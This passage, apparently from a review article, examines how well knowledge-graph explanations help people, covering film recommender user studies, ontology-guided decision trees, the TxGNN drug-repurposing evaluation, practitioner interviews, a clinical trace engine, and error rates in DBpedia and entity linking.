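X holds the user's ratings, and W₁ holds the learned weights. M has a 1 where DBpedia links a film to an entity and a 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it removes every connection that is not in the graph. The function g maps the results to the range from 0 to 1.

The system trains a separate network for each user. If someone gives high ratings to several Nolan films, the unit for Nolan tends to get a high weight. The system uses these weights to choose films, and it explains each recommendation by listing the film's highest-weighted features. As with attention in RippleNet, a high weight doesn't prove that a feature contributed most to the choice, but the system did use the weights to make it.

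In the study, 892 volunteers each rated at least 15 films and received five recommendations. They rated the recommended films, read one randomly assigned type of explanation, and rated the top two again. Then they watched the trailers and rated those two films once more. The researchers used the three ratings to calculate two measures:

- Persuasiveness is the average rise in a film's rating after people read the explanation.
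- Effectiveness is the average gap between the rating after the explanation and the rating after the trailer. A smaller gap is better, because it means the explanation gave people an accurate idea of how much they would like the film.

An explanation can be persuasive without helping people judge accurately. Suppose someone gives a film three stars, raises this to five after reading the explanation, and returns to three after watching the trailer. The explanation was very persuasive, but it made the person's estimate worse.

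Personalised explanations did better than explanations based on popularity or on randomly chosen features of the films. They did best when they explained why the user might prefer one of the two films to the other. Facts about actors, directors and writers improved trust and effectiveness more than categories did, perhaps because people are more likely to know them. Bellini and colleagues did not report whether people estimated their enjoyment better with an explanation than without one, although they had collected ratings from before the explanation. A trailer is also a poor substitute for a film, because its makers design it to persuade.

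The later ExpLOD study used a similar measure, with book excerpts and songs in place of trailers where appropriate. Its results show that trust can rise without any improvement in people's estimates:

| Domain | Trust, shared properties | Trust, broader | Rating gap, shared properties | Rating gap, broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3.39 | 3.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Books | 3.25 | 3.41 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
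| Music | 3.25 | 3.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Broader connections significantly increased trust in all three domains. The gap between the two ratings grew slightly for films and music and shrank for books, but none of these overall changes was significant. Measuring only trust would have made the broader explanations look clearly better.

Studies of explanations that don't necessarily come from a knowledge graph also suggest that people's preferences are a poor guide. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) asked 129 people about explanations based on the features of popular films. Participants rated purely positive explanations higher than those that also mentioned drawbacks, although the drawbacks could have helped them avoid a film they would dislike. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) found that bias had more effect in explanations presented as lists of aspects than in those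 written as ordinary prose. Explanations from graphs are often such lists.

People may also want explanations mainly when something seems wrong. In *Do Users Appreciate Explanations of Recommendations?*, an online study of film recommendations, users did not always appreciate explanations but wanted them when they were dissatisfied with the recommended films. A persuasive explanation could then lead someone to dismiss a justified doubt.

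### Reading a model through an ontology

Questionnaires measure only whether people think they understand a system. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) tested understanding more directly. They modified Trepan, a program that approximates a neural network with a decision tree (a series of questions leading to an answer). Trepan normally picks the question with the highest information gain, the one that best separates the network's different answers. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, gives priority to questions about general concepts, on the theory that people understand these more easily.

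It measures how specific a feature X is by counting the concepts that fall under it in an ontology:

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts under X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

Trepan Reloaded then multiplies the feature's information gain by 1 − IC(X). Suppose an ontology for loans has 100 concepts, with ten under "gender" and two under "self-employed". Their IC values are 0.5 and 0.85. If gender has an information gain of 0.3 and self-employment 0.4, the adjusted values are 0.15 and 0.06. The algorithm therefore splits on gender, although self-employment separates the network's answers better.

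The study's 63 participants were students and acquaintances of the researchers. Most already knew something about decision trees, and 28 had doctorates. They used trees for either loan applications or heart disease. Some trees were made with the ontology and some without, and the participants did not know which were which. They applied a tree to a described case (classification), judged whether a statement about the tree was true (inspection), and said what someone could do to change the tree's decision (action).

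| Task | Correct without ontology (%) | Correct with ontology (%) | Seconds without ontology | Seconds with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87 | 94 | 43 | 24 |
| Inspection | 78 | 90 | 28 | 21 |
| Action | 49 | 67 | 117 | 58 |

People were more accurate and faster on all three tasks when the trees were made with the ontology. They also felt more confident. In a fourth task, which asked them to compare pairs of trees, they tended to find the trees made with the ontology easier to understand. The accuracy results are stronger evidence than ratings of how transparent an explanation seems, because the questions had right answers.

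However, the study marked people's answers against the tree's output, not the network's. The loan trees agreed with their network on about 93 per cent of cases with or without the ontology. For heart disease, agreement was 89 per cent without it and 88 per cent with it. A rough calculation suggests that this small loss of agreement doesn't cancel the ontology's benefit. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the tree's mistakes, someone using a loan tree would predict the network's decision about 88 per cent of the time with the ontology and 82 per cent without it.

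Two models can make mostly the same decisions for different reasons. The ontology for loans had no concepts for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not use either in its trees. In one pair of small trees, credit history appeared in the ordinary tree but not in the one made with the ontology, which tested gender first. An applicant who read the second tree might conclude that gender mattered most to the network and credit history not at all. Both conclusions could be wrong, because the features in the tree depended partly on what the ontology contained. The same applicant could answer correctly in the action task without learning what would change the network's decision.

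It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the ontology's structure. For each domain, the study compared three pairs of trees, one for each size. The trees in a pair used different features, some of which may have been more familiar to people. The benefit remained after Confalonieri and colleagues accounted for differences in the trees' complexity. A comparison with trees built from hand-picked familiar features would show whether an ontology is needed.

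### Experts judging possible uses for drugs

Unlike most film viewers, experts may be able to tell that a link in an explanation is irrelevant or that an important one is missing. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) presents TxGNN, a graph neural network that predicts new uses for existing drugs. It is trained on a medical knowledge graph with about 8 million links, covering 17,080 diseases. For a disease with little data, TxGNN uses information from similar diseases.

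The explanations come from a post-hoc method called GraphMask, which gives every link an importance score between 0 and 1. The system then shows paths of important links from the drug to the disease. When the researchers tested the model with only the links that scored above 0.5, the main accuracy measure fell only slightly, from 0.890 to 0.886, compared with a fall to 0.628 when they used only the remaining links. This is good evidence that the important links contain most of the information needed for the predictions. But these links made up 14.9 per cent of the graph on average, or about 1.2 million links, while an expert sees only a few paths. The test therefore supports the scores as a whole more than it supports any one path.

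Twelve people took part in the user study: five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each judged 16 predictions, of which 12 were correct, and the researchers compared judgements made with and without the explanations. With explanations, participants were 46 per cent more accurate and 49 per cent more confident, but took longer to decide. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. Eight said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations.

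Unlike most of the film studies, this one measured whether people made correct judgements. The extra time is also a good sign, since it suggests the experts thought about the paths before accepting them. But with only 12 participants, the size of the improvement is very uncertain, and the evidence that accuracy improved at all is fairly weak (p = 0.044).

Another problem is that three quarters of the predictions were correct, so people could improve their accuracy just by accepting more of them. The invented figures below show two ways explanations could produce the same result.

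| Situation | Correct predictions accepted (of 12) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 4) | Right judgements (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Explanations make people accept everything | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Explanations help people tell right from wrong | 9 | 1 | 12 |

In both cases with explanations, the number of right judgements rises by 50 per cent, close to the reported 46 per cent. Only the column for wrong predictions shows whether people have become better judges or more trusting. Huang and colleagues write that the explanations helped experts to "identify failure points", but their results section gives no separate figure for the four wrong predictions. They also report that explanations made people significantly more confident in correct predictions, but this would happen whether people had become better judges or more trusting.

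One of their examples shows how easily a path can support a conclusion. TxGNN's top suggestion for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare disorder that affects brain development, was zolpidem, a sedative. This seemed a bad choice at first, because zolpidem sedates by acting on receptors connected with the gene GABRG2. The explanation included the same gene and suggested that the drug's action on it might reduce susceptibility to autism. The researchers then found anecdotal reports and some clinical studies in which zolpidem had stimulated people with brain injuries or developmental disorders. The prediction may prove useful, but the link to GABRG2 fitted both the objection to the drug and the argument for it, so an expert would need evidence from outside the path to choose between them.

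### Outcomes that researchers rarely measure

The table sorts what the four largest or most detailed studies measured.

| Study | Liking and trust | Understanding | Better decisions | Detecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musto and colleagues, 2018 | Ratings of trust, persuasion and engagement | People's own ratings | Gap between ratings before and after a trailer, excerpt or song | No |
| Bellini and colleagues | Trust, satisfaction and rise in ratings | People's own answers | Gap between ratings before and after a trailer | No |
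| Confalonieri and colleagues | Ratings of confidence | Questions about the tree, and ratings | Choice of an action that would change the tree's decision | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Confidence, satisfaction and willingness to rely on predictions | Questionnaires and interviews | Share of predictions judged correctly | Four wrong predictions, with no separate result |

Direct tests of understanding and decisions are less common than ratings because they take more work. Researchers need tasks with known answers, and in medicine they also need participants who can do them. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) found only two papers on techniques to help people understand explanations of graph neural networks, one about new uses for drugs and one about recommendations.

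Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita (2026) argue in *Agentic Personas for Adaptive Scientific Explanations with Knowledge Graphs* that most explanations ignore differences in how experts reason, and that experts are too scarce to give feedback on every adjustment. They propose using personas to adapt the explanations. This could make development cheaper, but a persona's approval would not show that an explanation helps a real pharmacist reject a bad prediction.

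### Comparisons that would show what helped

Suppose people trust a recommendation of Dunkirk more after seeing a knowledge graph path that shows Nolan also directed Interstellar. They may be responding to the model's actual reasons, to a useful fact about the film, or just to the presence of an explanation. Comparing the effect of showing the path with that of showing no explanation can't separate these possibilities, but four other comparisons could.

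Researchers could test whether people respond to the model's reasons by showing them a path that is true but that the model didn't use. If the recommender used other viewers' choices, some users could see the path through Nolan and others an accurate statement about those viewers. Equal trust in both would mean that people can't tell which explanation is faithful. Two of the film studies come close to this test. Bellini and colleagues included explanations made of randomly chosen but true features, and when these were categories, people lowered their ratings of the films. So people notice when an explanation has little to do with their tastes. In the ExpLOD study, the properties matched people's tastes but the collaborative filter hadn't used them, and for films this made no significant difference to how well people thought they understood. Together, these results suggest that people judge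 an explanation by how well it matches their tastes and can't tell whether it reflects the model's reasons.

Researchers could test whether people check the facts in an explanation by showing some pharmacists a path from a corrupted graph, such as one stating that a drug acts on a protein it doesn't affect. If these pharmacists accepted the prediction as often as those shown the true path, they would be trusting the explanation without examining it. Raman and colleagues had three people rate how sensible corrupted paths looked, but the raters did not have to use the paths to make a decision.

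An expert can learn from a TxGNN path which proteins a drug acts on and how they relate to the disease. These facts may help the expert judge the drug whether or not the model used them. To separate the value of the information from the value of explaining the model, researchers could give another group the same facts without the graph, as ordinary notes from a medical reference work, and not call them the model's reasons. If both groups did equally well, the path would still be useful, but as a way of looking up facts.

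Finally, a study needs to include enough cases where the model is wrong and report their results separately. In the TxGNN study, 48 of the 192 judgements concerned wrong predictions, split between the conditions with and without explanations. This is too few to detect anything but a large effect. Researchers also need to choose wrong predictions that look reasonable, since experts will reject an absurd one without help.

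### When more trust does harm

Trust is useful if people rely on a system more when it is right than when it is wrong. An explanation that increases trust equally in both cases makes both correct and incorrect predictions more influential. Which effect matters more depends on how often the model is right.

Suppose the invented experts from the table of 16 predictions judged 100 predictions instead, of which only ten were correct. This may be more realistic for new uses of drugs, since Huang and colleagues say that predicted drugs would need extensive screening for safety and efficacy. Experts without explanations, who accept half of everything, would make 50 right judgements. Experts whose explanations help them tell right from wrong would make 75, the same proportion as before. Experts whose explanations lead them to accept everything would make only ten. For this last group, the explanations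 that raised accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent in the study would lower it to 10 per cent in practice, and the experts would send 90 useless or harmful drugs for further testing instead of 45.

A mistaken film recommendation usually wastes only an evening. In medicine or lending, the person who trusts the explanation may not be the one harmed by the mistake. A clinician reassured by a plausible path may stop looking for evidence against it, and the patient has no chance to object. A loan applicant who reads a clear but unfaithful tree may spend months changing something that had no effect on the decision.

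## Reports from practice and errors in the graphs

People who build and use knowledge graphs at work know things that a user study can't show, such as which facts turn out to be wrong and which displays their colleagues ignore. Their reports seldom include a comparison group, so they are better evidence about the state of the graphs than about whether explanations help. Researchers have also measured some of the errors in the graphs directly.

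### Interviews with practitioners

Li, Appleby and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Graphs in Practice*, interviewed 19 people from eight organisations, in fields including health, finance and cybersecurity. Fifteen used graphs with machine learning. Nine searched them for paths, such as links between a disease and possible treatments, and five used them as catalogues of their organisation's data. One participant was developing a program to spot objects in unusual places. It would flag a hammer in a kitchen because the graph links hammers to wrenches and shovels, not to the pots and plates around it.

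Data quality was the most common complaint, raised by 15 of the 19 participants. They described missing, wrong or obsolete facts and duplicate entries. Nine had trouble with ambiguous entities. One participant's team regularly rebuilt its graph from outside sources and had no easy way to keep rejected links from coming back. Four of the nine who searched for paths complained about entities that too many paths run through. In a film graph, "drama" would be such an entity, because it connects thousands of films that have little else in common.

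Twelve participants said that end users can't interpret diagrams of nodes and links once a graph has thousands of entities. One company's developers put a lot of work into an interactive graph display, but users couldn't make sense of it and preferred a table. Another participant found that users stop trusting results when the displayed graph becomes too complex. A path of three links is simple enough to avoid this problem, but some explainers, such as RAW-Explainer, can return hundreds of triples.

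Li and colleagues recruited 19 participants from their own professional contacts, and ten of them worked at the same research centre. Only two of the 19 were mainly consumers of a graph's results, so most of what the study reports about end users comes from the people who build systems for them.

Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, in *Towards Explainable Automated Knowledge Engineering with Human-in-the-loop*, studied explanations for programs that build and extend graphs, for example by extracting facts from text or predicting missing links. (They are not the group behind *KG4RecEval*.) Between August and November 2023 they interviewed 13 people, seven from universities, two from research institutes and four from companies. Twelve had experience of explaining models or results to others, but they used almost none of the published explanation methods in their daily work. The most common approach,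 which six used, was to pick out examples, including errors.

The researchers also showed participants explanations from published papers. Each participant usually saw two, for a task they knew well. Of 28 responses, five were positive, 13 were negative, and in ten the participant found the explanation reasonable but not fully trustworthy. Four of the five positive responses were to logical rules. In eight responses, participants complained that the explanation gave too little information, and in six they questioned whether the method could explain every result reliably.

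Both people who saw an explanation from Kelpie rejected it, although removing the facts Kelpie identifies often changes the prediction. Two people are too few to judge the method, and participants saw each example on a slide instead of trying the method on their own data.

### A clinical system with complete traces

Das (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, describes an engine that explains the output of a separate diagnostic program, which uses a medical knowledge graph. The engine works in four steps:

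1. It reads the patient's measurements, the diagnostic program's score for a disease, and the importance of each measurement for that disease.
2. For each measurement, it records separately whether a value exists, how completely the graph represents it, and how strongly it supports the disease, from 0 to 1.
3. It applies rules. If a critical measurement is missing, one rule marks the evidence as incomplete. If a fixed policy lists a test that would fill the gap, another rule recommends that test.
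4. For every rule it applies, it stores the facts used, the rule's identifier, the conclusion, and a reason or source. It then writes its report from these records.

The separate records in the second step keep the engine from mistaking a value of 0 for a missing result. One patient assessed for dengue had a white-cell result that did not support the diagnosis, so its value was 0. A simpler program might have asked for the test again. The engine treated the test as done and recommended tests for the virus itself, which the patient had not had.

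Das checked the stored records of 6,720 patients. Each patient had one trace for each of three diseases, and all 20,160 traces contained the required fields, which the paper calls 100 per cent trace completeness. The check also found 3,036 cases, out of about a million, in which one table recorded a measurement as present and another marked it as missing. In a second check, the engine ran on 25 patients without a failure. Das concludes that the results show that the system can be audited but do not establish "clinical correctness or utility".

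A system can be audited if someone can trace each recommendation back to the rule and facts that produced it. It is clinically correct if those rules and facts are medically right, and useful if it improves doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes. Suppose someone enters the wrong threshold for platelets, so that the engine treats a normal count as a sign of dengue. Every trace that uses this rule would still list the count, the rule, the conclusion and the source, so trace completeness would remain 100 per cent even though the engine misclassified every normal count. A doctor could find the mistake by reading the trace, but only if they knew the right threshold.

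The traces explain the recommended tests by construction, because the rules produce those recommendations. They explain the diagnosis less fully, because the engine takes the disease score from the diagnostic program without recalculating it. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026), which describes that program, states that its experiments did not test logical inference or reports written by a language model. Das's engine can use a language model to word its reports, but the checks did not cover that option either.

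Checking clinical correctness takes medical experts. In *Import What You Need* (2026), two physicians reviewed 240 templates of medical knowledge that a system adds to graphs of patients' records. They did not know where each template came from or how it affected the system's accuracy. Every relation was correct in 96.7 per cent of the templates for common diagnoses and 90.8 per cent of those for rare ones. The physicians found errors serious enough to distort a prediction in four templates, one for a common diagnosis and three for rare ones. Errors about rare diseases may also be harder to notice in use, since fewer doctors know those diseases well.

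### Hospitals and companies

A search of the medical research database PubMed for hospital trials published since 2023 found none that measured whether explanations from a knowledge graph improved care. Such evidence may still exist, because one search can miss a trial and this one did not cover companies' field tests or audits.

The review *Application of knowledge graphs in health management for chronic disease patients* covers 15 studies. None directly tested whether a graph-based system improved clinical decisions, for instance by reducing misdiagnosis, or measured whether it saved clinicians time. The expert evaluation of TxGNN did measure decisions, but it used prepared cases.

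The closest results from hospitals measure agreement with doctors. *Recent Advances in Leveraging AI for Scalable and Extensible Biomedical Knowledge Management* describes a system for stomach cancer, built on a graph of Chinese treatment guidelines, that matched 92.96 per cent of a specialist team's past treatment decisions. This is encouraging, but it can't show that the system would improve treatment. The team made the matching decisions without it, and in the other 7 per cent of cases the system may have been right or wrong.

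Some developers state what testing their systems still need. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* calls for prospective studies at several hospitals before anyone uses the system for real treatment decisions. Vendors tend to be more confident. IMO Health's *Achieving reliable, explainable AI with a clinically grounded knowledge graph* promises less rework and more accurate coding and billing. It puts the cost of reworking a denied insurance claim at $25 to $118, but that figure doesn't show how much the product reduces rework.

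### Wrong and missing facts in DBpedia

Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026), in *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, checked about 600,000 triples from DBpedia. DBpedia's ontology often specifies what kinds of things a relation should connect, and the researchers compared these kinds with the declared class of each entity. For example, the relation "occupation" should lead to a type of job, so a program can reject the triple (Ibn al-Tilmidh, occupation, Baghdad) because Baghdad is a city.

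They used two lists of subjects that every Wikipedia should cover, along with 1,000 randomly chosen entities. In the table, a triple matches if each end has the expected class.

| Entities | Triples per entity | Match (%) | Too little information to tell (%) | Contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 important subjects | 120 | 33 | 50 | 16 |
| About 10,000 important subjects | 58 | 36 | 49 | 15 |
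| 1,000 random entities | 6 | 48 | 34 | 18 |

A contradiction doesn't always mean that the triple is wrong. In DBpedia, only academic journals are supposed to have an "academic discipline", so the check rejects the triple that gives physics as Albert Einstein's discipline. Two of the researchers therefore judged a smaller sample by hand. Among 1,243 triples about 50 important subjects, they accepted 1,008, or 81 per cent. The automatic check had found contradictions in 262 of these triples, and the researchers accepted 123 of them. Among 208 triples about 50 random entities, they accepted 197, or 95 per cent.

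The researchers accepted a triple if it made sense, even if it was inaccurate, so neither figure measures how many triples were true. A wrong but plausible birthplace, for example, would pass. The researchers also counted doubtful triples as unacceptable and had removed some unsuitable types of triple beforehand.

The table also shows that DBpedia's coverage is uneven. The important subjects had about 20 times as many triples each as the random entities, even though the researchers collected at most 50 per relation for each entity. The 89 random entities in science had only 53 triples between them. For many of these entities, a system that explains predictions by paths would have no path to show. Gaps can also distort what a model learns, as when models trained on YAGO3-10 predicted birthplaces from football teams. Because a missing triple may still be true, a user can't take the absence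 of a path as evidence that two things are unconnected.

### Matching names to the right entities

Many graphs take their facts from text, so a program has to decide which entity each name refers to. Suppose a film graph merges the actor Steve McQueen with the director of the same name. It would then contain these triples:

- (Bullitt, starring, Steve McQueen)
- (Steve McQueen, directed, 12 Years a Slave)

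A user who checked them one at a time would accept both, but the path from Bullitt to 12 Years a Slave is false because it treats two different people as one.

*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) estimated how often such matches are right in a collection of medical abstracts about the gut and the brain. A program had matched 11,184 mentions of diseases, bacteria, drugs and other things to entries in standard vocabularies. Checking them all would have taken experts too long, so the researchers used a sample.

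They divided the mentions into five groups by type and put identical wordings together within each group. They then drew wordings at random, giving common ones a higher chance, and checked up to five mentions of each. They estimated each group's accuracy by averaging the results for its wordings. For the overall accuracy, they weighted each group by its size. If one group held 60 per cent of the mentions and was 95 per cent accurate, and another held the rest and was 85 per cent accurate, the overall accuracy would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 91 per cent.

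After 2,749 checks, Martinelli and colleagues estimated that 91.5 per cent of the matches were correct, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. They counted a match as wrong if the entry was too general. Experts had already marked the names in these abstracts, so a program that also has to find the names would probably make more mistakes.

### How errors add up along a path

A path is fully correct only if every triple in it is correct. If each triple is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, a path of n steps is fully correct with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and three steps:

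0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

Although only one triple in 20 is wrong, about one three-step path in seven contains at least one error. The probability that every triple is correct falls to 0.77 for a five-step path, and to 0.63 for the nine triples in three separate three-step paths.

Errors in real graphs are often not independent. If a program matches a name to the wrong entity, several triples about that entity may be wrong together. For a path of three triples that are each 95 per cent reliable, the chance that all three are correct is between 0.85, if no two errors occur in the same path, and 0.95, if the errors always occur together. Assuming independence gives about 0.86, near the bottom of that range.

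The calculation also assumes that the paths shown to users are typical of the graph. They may be more likely than average to contain errors if a system looks for surprising connections, such as new uses for drugs. A false triple can join two unrelated things, creating a path that looks like a discovery.

An explanation can be faithful even when the graph contains an error. If a recommender followed the false path through Steve McQueen, showing that path accurately describes what it did. A developer who recognises the mistake can separate the two men in the graph, but a user who doesn't know there are two will probably find the explanation convincing.
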